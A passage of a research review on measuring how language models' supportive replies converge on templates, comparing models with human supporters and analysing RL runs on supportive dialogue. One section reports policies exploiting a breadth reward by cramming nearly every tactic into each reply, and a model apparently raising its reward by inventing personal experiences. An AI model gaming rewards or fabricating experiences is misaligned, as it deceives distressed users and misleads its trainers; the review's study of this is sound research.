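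Gueorguieva and colleagues acknowledge that some hired writers may have used AI. If so, answers written without it would probably match the template even less often. This is a serious problem for anyone collecting a human reference corpus now. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) discarded a small set of crowdsourced answers because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

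### Liked, but where does it come from?

In Study 1, 500 people rated the answers for empathy on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. The models' answers averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, and the hired writers' answers averaged 3.71. Gueorguieva and colleagues conclude that models have learned a template people like. The ratings make this plausible, but they don't separate the template's effect from other qualities raters may have liked in the models' answers, such as polish.

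The study's data could test the idea more directly. About 117 of the hired writers' 290 answers matched Pattern 5. If these scored higher than the rest on the same posts, that would suggest that the template itself is attractive. Even then, the tactics these answers share might matter more than their order.

Because three model families share the template, Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that differences in training data and other training choices had little effect on it. But the similarity could equally come from shared training data, including text that other models wrote. The study also included no base model or intermediate checkpoint, so it can't show whether pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning produced the template. A team with its own checkpoints can find out by measuring the coverage of a fixed set of patterns on the same prompts throughout the run.

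### Clustering answers instead

An algorithm can also group similar answers without anyone proposing a pattern. It can work on sentence embeddings, which need no labels, or on tactic strings. The distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other, so XPVA and XPVIA are one edit apart.

Embeddings tend to group answers by topic, such as funerals or exams, whatever tactics the answers use. Clustering the answers to each prompt separately avoids this but can't find a template that spans prompts. Tactic strings don't contain the topic, but they do contain labelling noise. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that when different raters labelled the same answer, their strings differed by 3.7 edits on average, in strings of about 10.6 letters. Two answers whose strings are three edits apart may therefore have the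 same structure, so clusters that depend on such small differences aren't reliable.

The number of clusters found depends heavily on the method. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues claimed that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and 12 topics. Depending on the topic, one algorithm found 22–41 clusters, another 6–17 and a third 4–23. On 2,150 time metaphors shared by Jiang's team, the same three algorithms found 42, 5 and 4 clusters. The original claim rested on a two-dimensional plot, and in Schaeffer and colleagues' data such plots preserved only 25–41% of the variation in the embeddings.

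A team should therefore try several methods and a range of cluster numbers, and repeat each with different random seeds. Agreement between seeds doesn't by itself show that the answers form natural groups, because an algorithm can divide a continuous spread of answers at the same places every time. *JE-IRT* (2025) clustered exam questions into 37 to 87 groups, with ten seeds for each number of groups. The results hardly varied between seeds, but the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, was low for every number.

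Algorithms that join answers above a certain similarity need a sensible cut-off. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas in response to the same prompt typically had a cosine similarity of 0.70–0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. For supportive language, annotators could pick pairs of replies to the widower that make clearly different moves, and the team could set the cut-off above the similarity of most of those pairs.

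### Following a cluster through training

The share of answers in the largest cluster is often a steadier measure than the number of clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model note what each of their 750 time metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the next most common comparison in 18.4%. They also calculated an effective number of comparisons, using the Vendi score's formula with the shares in place of the eigenvalues. This number was 6.2 for all the answers but 1.9 for the 617 that offered a single metaphor. The river's share changed much less, from 80.5% to 85.1%.

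The two measures work best together because the effective number alone can be misleading. A policy whose answers are split equally between two clusters has an effective number of 2. A policy with 80% of its answers in one cluster and 5% in each of four others has an effective number of 2.2, although most people would consider it far more formulaic.

Like the list of part-of-speech templates, the clusters must stay the same throughout the run. A team could cluster a pool of answers from early, middle and late checkpoints once, and assign every other answer to the nearest cluster. Clusters built only from the first checkpoint would not include a template that appears later. Answers far from every cluster should go into an "other" category.

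Plotting every cluster's share also helps, since the largest cluster at step 100 may not be the largest at step 1,000. If one template falls from 40% to 5% between those steps while another rises from 5% to 40%, the largest share is the same at both steps, even though the policy has switched templates.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, could define their categories before training began because they pretrained small models on sets of mathematical solutions with recognisable formats. In one run, 62% of the starting model's answers had one format and 28% another. Reinforcement learning made the rarer format dominant within the first pass through the training problems. After the researchers doubled the amount of pretraining data in the more common format, the starting shares were similar, but that format became dominant and accuracy fell. A template's starting share therefore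 doesn't always predict whether it will become dominant. In a different run, a stronger KL penalty left some answers in a second format with little loss of accuracy.

Shares can also change quickly and reverse. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorted a model's answers into modes and found that one mode disappeared between steps 20 and 40. In another run, the original model's style returned after step 100. A team that saved a checkpoint only every 200 steps could have missed both changes.

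Finally, people have to read the clustered replies to check whether they share a structure. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) chose the number of clusters from the embeddings alone and described each cluster only after fixing which texts belonged to it, so the descriptions couldn't influence the grouping. A team studying supportive replies could do the same, then mix random samples from every cluster, remove the cluster names, and ask annotators to group the replies by structure. If the annotators' groups don't match the clusters, the algorithm has probably grouped the replies by topic or length instead of by template.

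### Comparing the questions that texts answer

Tactics have to be defined in advance, so a repeated move that the codebook doesn't distinguish will go unnoticed. *QUDsim* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the structure of two texts without a list of moves. It uses the idea from linguistics that each passage answers an implicit question. GPT-4o divides a text into segments, removes names and other details, and writes one or two general questions that each segment answers. GPT-4o then looks for sentences in a second text that answer the same questions.

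The similarity from segment i of the first text to segment j of the second is

sim(i → j) = average over i's questions of (answering sentences in j / answering sentences in the whole second text)

Suppose the advice to the widower yields the question "What could the person do next?" Four sentences in the reply to the student answer it, and three of them are in one segment, so the similarity to that segment is 0.75. The final score is the harmonic mean of the similarities in both directions, so if the similarity in the opposite direction is 0.5, the score is 0.6. Two segments count as aligned when both similarities exceed a chosen threshold, and a template is a run of consecutive segments that align in the same order.

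Namuduri and colleagues tested the method on obituaries, stories and blog posts, using alignments by linguistics students as the reference. The method's F1 score was 0.38, compared with 0.29 for embedding similarity and 0.36 for a small language model asked to judge structural similarity directly. These scores are low, partly because the task is subjective. When two students looked for the sentences that answered a question, they agreed on fewer than half of them on average.

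Obituaries by the same model for different people shared more structure than obituaries by human journalists. Pairs of texts by different models shared an average of 0.8–1.2 two-segment templates, compared with 0.3–0.9 for pairs of one model text and one human text, so the ranges overlap slightly. The sample contained 90 model texts and only 10 human texts. The human texts were more than twice as long, and none of the sample was supportive language.

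These scores make the method better suited to exploration than to tracking a run. A team could apply it to the answers that its tactic patterns fail to match. If many of those answers address the same questions in the same order, such as what the person has already tried and who else knows, the team can add the missing moves to its codebook and relabel all the checkpoints.

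## Comparing models with people in support conversations

Comparing two checkpoints shows how a policy changed during training, but not whether its answers became more or less like the support people give each other. Measuring that requires a human reference corpus, a set of support messages written by people. The measured distance between the model's messages and the corpus depends heavily on who wrote the human messages and in what setting.

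### Whose support?

Trained counsellors follow a method, and many work with strangers in crisis. Paid writers, like the psychology graduates whom Gueorguieva and colleagues hired, know the field but answer posts from people who will never write back. Peers recruited for a study often have little or no training and talk for a few minutes with someone they don't know. Forum users choose which posts to answer, and their comments often describe their own experience.

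Some corpora fall between these groups. ESConv, introduced in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, comes from supporters who had learned a staged method. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues note in *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* (2024) that the method follows Clara Hill's theory of helping skills, whose three stages are exploration, insight and action. A model that gives advice straight away may therefore look further from ESConv than from a forum.

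*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) describes four other corpora. Mechanical Turk and Prolific are sites that recruit people for paid online tasks and studies.

| Corpus | Supporters | People sharing a problem | Median turns | Median words per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Mechanical Turk workers | Mechanical Turk workers | 5 | 75 |
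| EPITOME (public part) | Reddit users | Reddit users | 2 | 72 |
| Perceived Empathy | Prolific recruits | Prolific recruits | 2 | 226 |
| Lend an Ear pilot | Prolific recruits | None (not a human) | 13 | 385 |

None of these groups represents people in general. A developer building a companion app might reasonably compare it with peers, and one building a tool for a crisis line should compare it with trained counsellors.

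Peers recruited online may use AI to write their replies, as Gueorguieva and colleagues' hired writers may have done. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment on the Lend an Ear platform. An AI-text detector flagged 6–14% of the human supporters' texts in a sample of 50 conversations from each of four groups, though some of these may be false alarms. Corpora collected before chat assistants became common avoid the problem of AI-written replies.

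### Matching the conversations

The simplest way to match topic and turn position is to have the model continue human conversations. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues cut each test conversation in Empathetic Dialogues after every message from the person with the problem, gave a model the text up to that point, and collected its reply. Each model reply could then be compared with the human reply at the same point. Of the 5,255 human replies, 99.0% were unique, compared with 15.1% to 91.2% of replies from nine systems published between 2019 and 2022.

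The system with the highest share also began its replies with 759 different words, while people used 407. A model can therefore differ from people by being more varied, which isn't necessarily an improvement.

Matching turn position matters because supporters do different things as a conversation goes on. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) describes five interpretable stages found by fitting a statistical model to text-message counselling: introductions, introducing the problem, exploring it, solving it and wrapping up. If a team compared a model's first replies with all of a counsellor's replies, the model would seem to neglect problem solving.

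When a model continues a human conversation, the earlier replies are the human supporter's. The widower's second message, for example, responds to what the supporter asked him. This design therefore can't show whether the model would repeat its own earlier replies. Testing that requires whole conversations between the model and real or simulated people.

Length is harder to match. In 50 Lend an Ear pilot dialogues that Zhan and colleagues used as a benchmark, people wrote 20.6 words per turn. Two Qwen3 models, before any further training, wrote 70–75 words at the same points. Cutting their replies to 20 words would often keep the apology and remove the advice. A better approach is to ask the model for replies of about the human length and report results with and without that instruction.

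### Measuring the distance

To compare tactics, a team labels both corpora and calculates each tactic's share of all the labels. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the human shares P and the model's shares Q with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 bits when the shares are identical and 1 bit when the two corpora have no tactic in common. Unlike KL divergence, it always stays finite when one corpus never uses a tactic that the other uses.

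Suppose a team labels two human corpora and one checkpoint, with these invented results:

| Share of all labels | Chat supporters | Forum users | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Validation | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Advice | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| All other tactics | 30% | 45% | 20% |

The divergence between the model and the chat supporters is 0.077 bits, only about a third more than the 0.058 bits between the chat supporters and the forum users. The model is also 0.059 bits from the forum users, almost exactly as far as the chat supporters are. These distances are weak evidence that the model's choice of tactics is outside the human range. The evidence would be much stronger if the two human corpora were only 0.005 bits apart.

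The divergence is a sum over tactics, so the team can also measure how much each tactic contributes, which developers can act on more easily than the total. In the comparison with chat supporters, questioning contributes 0.038 of the 0.077 bits and advice contributes 0.025.

Two samples from the same source will also differ by chance. With ten tactics and 600 independent labels in each sample, the expected divergence is about 0.005 bits. Labels from the same dialogue aren't independent, so the actual divergence will usually be higher. A team can estimate it by repeatedly splitting the human dialogues into random halves and measuring the divergence between the two halves.

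A small divergence doesn't rule out a template. If every reply used the same sequence of tactics, and that sequence contained them in the same proportions as human replies do overall, the divergence would be zero. The team therefore still needs the diversity measures and pattern searches that compare individual replies.

MAUVE compares whole texts instead of labelled tactics. It converts every text in both corpora into an embedding, clusters all the embeddings together, and calculates the share of each corpus in each cluster. This again gives two distributions, P and Q. For many values of λ between 0 and 1, MAUVE forms the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and plots a point with the coordinates

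exp(−c · KL(Q ‖ R)) and exp(−c · KL(P ‖ R))

where c is a fixed constant. The score is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 when the two distributions match and close to 0 when they hardly overlap.

The two coordinates respond to different faults. KL(Q ‖ R) is large when the model writes things people rarely write, and KL(P ‖ R) is large when it leaves out things people often write. A policy that gives everyone the same plausible condolence mainly has the second fault.

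MAUVE works best with thousands of texts, far more than the 315 human turns in the Lend an Ear sample. Embeddings reflect topic and length as well as style, so if the two sets of texts differ in topic or length, the score may mostly measure those differences. The score also depends on the embedding model and the number of clusters. A team should therefore compare the model with people, and one human corpus with another, using the same settings and equal numbers of texts.

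### Repetition from one turn to the next

Zhan and colleagues compared stickiness, the chance that a tactic used in one turn appears again in the next, between two sets of dialogues. The model set had 322 emotional-support dialogues from two collections of real chats, with 1,719 replies by GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. The human set was the 50 Lend an Ear dialogues. The study also measured how similar consecutive turns were in wording and meaning.

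| Supporter | Pairs of turns | Shared word pairs | BERTScore | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 265 | 0.022 | 0.865 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,066 | 0.100 | 0.860 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 228 | 0.089 | 0.858 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 103 | 0.119 | 0.860 | 0.50 |

BERTScore matches each word in one text with the word closest in meaning in the other and averages the similarities. It barely distinguishes the models from people, but unrelated English sentences often score above 0.8, so there was little room for a difference. Zhan and colleagues conclude that standard measures miss the repetition of tactics. However, word-pair overlap was four to five times as high for the models as for people, a larger ratio than for stickiness. Word-pair overlap doesn't identify which tactic recurs, but a team that tracked it would have noticed the repetition.

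The models also used different tactics from people. They gave advice in 64–89% of turns and information in 63–80%. They asked questions in 25–34% of turns, compared with 42% for people.

These two sets of dialogues are poorly matched. The human supporters were Prolific recruits who had four minutes to respond to a work problem, while the chatbot users could raise anything and had chosen to ask a machine. Someone who asks a chatbot for practical steps in every message will rightly get advice in every reply. Zhan and colleagues call the benchmark "human–human", but Kumar and colleagues report that no human shared a problem in the pilot, and a language model played that part in the larger experiment. The comparison therefore uses the support people gave a simulated person, which may differ from the support they would give a friend.

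### How much stickiness comes from long replies

A supporter who uses more tactics per turn will repeat more of them by chance. Suppose tactic i appears in a share pᵢ of turns and each turn is independent of the one before. The probability that the tactic reappears is then simply pᵢ. Averaged over the ten tactics,

chance stickiness = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀)/10 = average number of tactics per turn/10

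because adding up the shares gives the average number of different tactics in a turn.

Zhan and colleagues don't give the number of tactics per turn for the three models in the table above. They do give it for people and for the untuned Qwen3 models on the same 50 dialogues:

| Supporter | Tactics per turn | Chance level | Observed stickiness | Excess over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.97 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
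| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

Correcting for chance removes most of the difference between people and these models. The smaller model exceeds its chance level by about as much as people exceed theirs. Dividing the excess by the largest excess possible (1 minus the chance level) gives 0.09 for people, 0.11 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger one, so the larger model is still about twice as repetitive as people on this scale.

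The calculation gives every tactic equal weight. If a team pools all occurrences, common tactics count for more, and the chance level becomes Σpᵢ²/Σpᵢ. Suppose five tactics each appear in 80% of turns and the other five in 10%. The average turn contains 4.5 tactics, so chance stickiness is 0.45 with equal weights but 0.72 with pooled occurrences. Pooling would shrink the excesses in the table further.

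A team can avoid the formula by pairing each turn with the preceding turn from a different dialogue. Stickiness in these artificial pairs gives a chance level that accounts for both reply length and uneven use of tactics.

Zhan and colleagues' plot of how often each tactic appears after a turn without it also accounts for reply length. If turns are independent, this probability and the tactic's stickiness both equal pᵢ, the share of turns that contain the tactic. Suppose advice appears in 60% of turns and has a stickiness of 0.8. It must follow 30% of the turns without advice to keep its overall share at 60%, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. The gap between 0.8 and 0.3 shows that turns depend on each other. The three older chat models have a large gap, so long replies alone don't explain their repetition.

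But differences between dialogues can also produce such a gap, even when the supporter is attentive to what each user wants. Suppose half the users want practical help and receive advice in 90% of turns, while the other half want to talk and receive it in 10%. Suppose also that, within each dialogue, whether a turn contains advice doesn't depend on the turn before. Across all dialogues, advice still follows 82% of turns that contain advice and 18% of those that don't.

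Shuffling the order of the supporter's turns within each dialogue separates the two explanations for the gap. If the gap stays the same, it comes from differences between dialogues. If it shrinks, the model is repeating what it has just done. Someone still has to read the dialogues, because the gap will also stay the same if a model gives a grieving man advice in every turn.

### What crisis counsellors' replies suggest

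The best evidence that varied replies go with better support comes from Althoff and colleagues, who studied 80,885 conversations between 408 counsellors and people who had texted a crisis service in 2013 and 2014. After each conversation, the service asked the person whether they felt better, the same or worse, and people answered for 19% of conversations. Among the 113 counsellors with enough rated conversations, the researchers compared the 40 most successful with the 40 least successful. People felt better after 66–86% of each counsellor's rated conversations in the most successful group, and after 42–59% in the least successful group.

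To compare replies fairly, the researchers looked for people who had described their situations in nearly the same words. They kept messages with at least ten close matches and counted, for each counsellor's reply, how many other replies used similar wording. The more successful counsellors' replies had fewer near-duplicates. These replies also borrowed less of the person's own wording, so their variety didn't come from repeating each person's details back to them.

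This finding doesn't show that generic replies do harm. Within the same group of counsellors, replies were about as generic in conversations that went well as in those that went badly. Counsellors who are less skilled or make less effort may simply use more generic wording. The more successful group also wrote longer replies (15.8 tokens on average, compared with 11.8), which gave them more room to differ.

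The same counsellors used several standard moves more often than the less successful group. They checked their understanding, with phrases such as "that sounds like", in 12.6% of replies, against 4.1% for the other group, and thanked the person in 6.3%, against 2.4%. Both groups' conversations went through the same stages, but the more successful counsellors got through the early ones faster and spent more time on solving the problem. Good counsellors can evidently reuse moves, and even their order, while fitting the words to the person.

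Successful counsellors also adapted more as a conversation went on. Althoff and colleagues divided conversations into fifths and compared the words counsellors used in conversations that went well with those they used in conversations that went badly. The difference started small and grew, much more so for the successful counsellors. A team could run the same test on a model by comparing its replies to people who feel better as the conversation continues with its replies to people who don't.

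Counsellors' language may also become more varied with experience. Zhang, Filbin and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Your Voice*, followed more than 3,400 counsellors and found that their language became more diverse across conversations and more distinct from other counsellors'. A policy that converges during training becomes less varied, though it learns from a grader rather than from real conversations as counsellors do.

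### Is distance from people a fault?

In the 69 chatbot dialogues that users rated afterwards, Zhan and colleagues found that higher stickiness went with less willingness to use the system again (a rank correlation of −0.287, p = 0.017). This was the only significant result among eight tests, and it wouldn't survive a standard correction for multiple tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.006. The other three correlations between stickiness and satisfaction were also negative, but weaker. Long replies could explain some of the relationship, since they raise stickiness and may annoy people for other reasons. The ratings also concern repetition by chatbots, so they don't show that users would prefer a model that resembles people more closely.

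The quality scores favour the models. On Zhan and colleagues' empathy aggregate, which runs from 1 to 5, the human replies in the 50 dialogues scored 2.90 and the untuned Qwen3 models scored 3.60 and 3.75. The aggregate combines six ratings by a language-model judge:

| Rating (1–5) | People | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating emotions | 1.98 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 1.47 | 2.50 | 3.20 |
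| Encouraging elaboration | 1.62 | 1.55 | 1.64 |
| Unsolicited advice (lower is better) | 1.93 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Focus on oneself (lower is better) | 1.48 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Dismissing emotions (lower is better) | 2.29 | 1.17 | 1.05 |

The models did better mostly because they validated and paraphrased more and dismissed people's feelings less often. They were no better at inviting people to say more or at holding back advice. A 20-word reply has less room than a 70-word one to validate a feeling and restate a problem, so length probably explains part of the difference. Even so, training a model to resemble these supporters would teach it to dismiss people's feelings more often.

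In their larger experiment, Kumar and colleagues classed 22% of supporters' messages as misattuned, for example because they gave unwanted advice or changed the subject to the supporter's own life. Some of the variety in human messages therefore comes from mistakes. They also measured each message's novelty as 1 minus its cosine similarity to the closest message by another supporter in the same scenario. For comparison, four chat models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, each held 20 conversations in each of five scenarios.

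| Conversations | Average novelty |
|---|---|
| Four chat models | 0.18–0.20 |
| Highest-scoring tenth of human conversations | 0.35–0.38 |
| Random human conversations | 0.44 |
| Lowest-scoring tenth of human conversations | 0.45–0.49 |

The best human supporters resembled each other more than average ones did, so some loss of variety is compatible with better support. But the models were much more alike than even the best supporters. The gap between the models and the best supporters was at least 0.15, slightly larger than the whole range among the human groups.

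As with the Reddit commenters, each model is compared with many different people, which may exaggerate the gap. Language models also did the scoring, and if they give higher scores to familiar validation, the top tenth will contain more of it. But human raters largely agreed with the scores. When 150 people compared pairs of conversations, the ranking based on their choices had a correlation of 0.75 with those scores.

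People can also give better support, at least as these judges score it, without becoming much more alike. Kumar and colleagues gave some participants personal feedback from an AI coach between conversations. The feedback raised their overall empathy score by about one standard deviation, and their messages were not significantly less novel than those of participants without coaching. Adding short instructional videos raised scores further and reduced novelty in the third conversation by 0.024, roughly a tenth of the gap between models and random human conversations.

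The variety among people who give good support is therefore a more sensible target than average human behaviour. The target should exclude a few human habits. For example, many people comfort others by describing their own experience, but a model that told the student "I failed anatomy too" would be lying. The team can leave self-disclosure out of the divergence and report it separately.

Judgments of which support is good also depend on who makes them. For six of nine ratings in the Perceived Empathy corpus, the people who had received support also rated it. Kumar and colleagues found that experts' ratings agreed only slightly with the recipients' (a median weighted kappa of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement), while crowdworkers' ratings agreed somewhat better, at 0.33. A reference group that experts select may therefore differ from one that recipients would choose.

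A higher score doesn't guarantee that people will prefer the replies. *What Makes an LLM Response Read as Empathic?* describes preference training that improved a composite of specificity, emotional reflection, word choice and diversity, mainly by targeting reflection, but human raters did not reliably prefer the new replies. A team that brings a model closer to a human reference should also ask the people receiving support whether they prefer the result.

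## Reinforcement learning runs on supportive dialogue

Few published experiments train a model on supportive dialogue and also measure changes in the variety of its replies. The most detailed are by Zhan and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 1,719 turns from real conversations with chatbots. The model wrote eight candidate replies at each turn.

The algorithm, GRPO, compares the eight replies by subtracting the group's average reward from each reply's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If every turn served as a prompt, three passes through the data in batches of 24 would come to about 215 updates.

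### A reward for quality alone

In the simplest runs, the only quality signal came from PsychoCounsel, a reward model trained on more than 36,000 pairs of counselling replies. Zhan and colleagues then tested the policies on the 315 supporter turns of the Lend an Ear dialogues. A language-model judge rated empathy, and a tagger labelled the tactics. Stickiness, the chance that a tactic from one turn appears again in the next, rose along with empathy:

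| Policy | Words per reply | Empathy (1–5) | Tactics per turn | Stickiness | Chance level | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untuned | 70 | 3.60 | 4.49 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 1.7B, quality reward | 199 | 4.42 | 6.43 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 4B, untuned | 75 | 3.75 | 4.65 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 4B, quality reward | 205 | 4.62 | 6.58 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

Zhan and colleagues don't report the last two columns, which were calculated from the published averages. The chance level is the number of tactics per turn divided by ten, which assumes all ten tactics count equally. The chance level rose by 0.19 in both models, while stickiness rose by only 0.14 and 0.10. Longer replies that use more tactics could therefore account for the whole increase in stickiness.

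The replies grew despite a penalty on length. For any reply over 200 tokens, the trainer multiplied the reward by 200 divided by the reply's token count. A 199-word reply is roughly 260 tokens, so it lost about a quarter of its reward. The policy still ended up writing replies of that length, which suggests that PsychoCounsel scored longer replies high enough to offset much of the penalty.

### Whose previous turn?

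The policies continued recorded conversations, so they saw the human supporter's earlier replies and not their own. If Zhan and colleagues had replaced a supporter's reply with a policy's, the seeker's next message would still have been answering the supporter. They also decided against live conversations, which would have required distressed people to confide in an experimental system.

In the paper's sample conversations, a reply's stickiness depends on the tactics in the human supporter's previous turn, so the averages in the table almost certainly do too. They measure how often the policy repeats tactics the human supporter has just used, and are little evidence of whether it repeats its own.

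A policy that validates, paraphrases, praises, advises and asks a question in every reply would have a stickiness of 1 in a live conversation. In a replayed conversation, it would repeat the human's tactic if and only if that tactic was one of those five. With equal weights, its stickiness would then be 0.5, which is the chance level for five tactics per turn.

An excess near zero is therefore compatible with both a flexible supporter and a completely rigid one. It means only that the policy's choice of tactics hardly depends on what the human supporter did last. The same limitation applies to the untuned models.

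### Rewards for novelty and breadth

Zhan and colleagues also tried to train variety directly. For each candidate reply, the tagger counts how many sentences use each of the ten tactics. With c(k) as the count for tactic k, the reply's tactic profile is

Q(k) = (c(k) + 0.1) / (sum of all counts + 1)

The added 0.1 prevents zeros. P(k) is the same profile for the supporter's previous turn. The two diversity rewards are

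novelty = Σ Q(k) · log[Q(k)/P(k)], capped at 5

breadth = −Σ Q(k) · log Q(k)

Novelty is the KL divergence between the reply's tactic profile and the previous turn's, so it is high when the reply uses tactics that the previous turn lacked. Breadth is the entropy of the reply's profile, so it is high when the reply spreads across many tactics.

Suppose the last turn to the widower contained two sentences of validation and two of advice. Three candidates for the next turn would score as follows:

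| Candidate reply | Novelty | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences of validation, two of advice | 0 | 1.35 |
| Two sentences of paraphrasing, two questions | 2.44 | 1.35 |
| One sentence of each of these four tactics | 0.77 | 1.80 |

The breadth reward scores an exact repeat of the last turn's tactics as highly as a reply with entirely new ones. The novelty reward scores the two differently, but it compares each reply only with the previous turn, so a policy that alternated between two stock replies with no tactics in common would keep earning a high novelty reward.

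The trainer rescaled the quality score and the diversity reward separately, so that the lowest of the eight candidates got 0 and the highest got 1 on each, and then added them. A tiny difference in quality could therefore count as much as a large difference in novelty. When both diversity rewards were used, each had half weight.

Another run tested word-level variety by adding a bonus for token entropy to the quality reward. Token entropy is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more possible next tokens.

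| Policy and reward | Words per reply | Empathy (1–5) | Tactics per turn | Stickiness | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, quality + token entropy | 168 | 4.38 | 5.85 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 1.7B, quality + novelty | 171 | 4.54 | 5.04 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1.7B, quality + breadth | 241 | 3.56 | 8.57 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1.7B, quality + both | 199 | 4.25 | 6.77 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 4B, quality + token entropy | 149 | 4.58 | 5.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
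| 4B, quality + novelty | 170 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 4B, quality + breadth | 197 | 3.49 | 8.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 4B, quality + both | 183 | 4.08 | 7.73 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The policies exploited the breadth reward by putting nearly nine of the ten tactics into every reply, and empathy fell slightly below the untuned level. The judge's rating for self-focus, which covers remarks like "I have been in that position as well", rose from about 1.1 to 3.6 in the smaller model and 4.2 in the larger. Self-disclosure is one of the ten tactics, so a model could apparently raise its reward by inventing personal experiences.

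Zhan and colleagues conclude that token-level diversity doesn't produce variety in tactics. The smaller model's results fit that conclusion, since the entropy bonus barely changed stickiness. In the larger model, stickiness was 0.57 with the bonus and 0.67 without it, but replies with the bonus were also shorter and used fewer tactics. Stickiness exceeded chance by about 0.01 either way.

The novelty reward gave the highest empathy scores at both model sizes. Compared with rewarding quality alone, it lowered both stickiness and its chance level by 0.14 in the smaller model. In the larger model, stickiness fell by 0.25 and the chance level by 0.19, so about three-quarters of the improvement came with using fewer tactics. Each setting has only one training run, and the significance tests resample the evaluation turns, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

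The paper's table doesn't quite support the claim that this version beat every baseline on stickiness as well as empathy. A prompt that listed the tactics used so far and asked for different ones lowered stickiness to 0.40 in both untuned models, compared with 0.51 and 0.42 for the novelty reward. Empathy was much lower with the prompt, at 3.89 and 3.78.

### Did the policy learn to vary?

The training conversations were also replays, and their previous turns came from the older chat models, which gave advice and information in most turns. A policy could therefore earn much of the novelty reward by always giving less advice and information, whatever the previous turn contained. For the larger model, the judge's score for unsolicited advice was 2.01 before training, 1.73 with the quality reward and 1.11 with novelty added. Less unwanted advice is welcome, but a policy that had only switched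 to a new fixed mix of tactics could produce the same scores.

Zhan and colleagues also point out that the novelty runs encouraged seekers to say more, with ratings for this up by about 200% from the untuned models. Most of that gain came from the quality reward, which had already raised the larger model's rating from 1.64 to 4.85. The novelty run scored 4.86.

The tagger is another weak point because it both supplied the novelty reward and measured the result. In one sample conversation, the human supporter's last turn was a question. The smaller novelty-trained model replied with three questions, but the tagger labelled none of them as questioning. Zhan and colleagues count six tactics in this reply, all new. On human text the tagger recognised questions very well (an F1 score of 0.94), so this error may be rare. But optimisation reinforces tagging errors that raise the policy's reward,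 so a team should have people relabel a sample of the final policy's replies.

None of these measures would detect a repeated phrase. Zhan and colleagues measured word overlap and BERTScore for the older chat models but not for the policies they trained, so the experiment doesn't show whether the wording converged. The three sample conversations suggest that it might have. These are the larger model's opening words in each:

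| Reward | Burnout after a promotion | Considering therapy | Losing a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | "It sounds like you're really struggling" | "You're doing so much already" | "It's completely okay to feel stuck" |
| Quality | "It sounds like you're carrying a lot" | "It sounds like you're carrying a lot" | "It sounds like you're carrying a lot" |
| Quality + novelty | "It sounds like you're carrying a lot" | "It sounds like you're already taking" | "It sounds like you're feeling a mix" |

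The smaller model trained for quality began all three of its replies with "I completely understand". All six of the larger model's replies after training asked the person about one small thing or step they could take. This habit probably predates the training, since all three untuned replies also recommended taking things in steps.

The authors selected these examples, and three replies per policy are too few to establish how common an opening is. The examples do show why a reward on tactic labels is not enough. "It sounds like you're carrying a lot" counts as paraphrasing and "You're not alone" as validation, whoever the seeker is, and the reward never compares replies to different seekers. Counting openings over all 315 turns, before and after training, would take an afternoon.

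### Repetition late in training

The most direct report of convergence is *COMPEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO to reason about a seeker's situation before replying. The grader, a language model trained on human annotations, gave 1 point for each of three correct reasoning steps, 1 if the reply matched or beat a reference, and 1 for a complete format. It deducted 1 point for each failure. *COMPEER* reports that replies became increasingly repetitive in the later stages of training and attributes this to a loss of entropy in the policy. It includes no curve or count of the repetition, so readers can't tell when it began, how far it went, or whether the reward was still rising.

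They do compare the finished models. In an automated test, a role-playing model conversed with each policy for five rounds, and two language-model graders scored the dialogues from 0 to 100. One dimension, called Expression, covers the diversity of responses:

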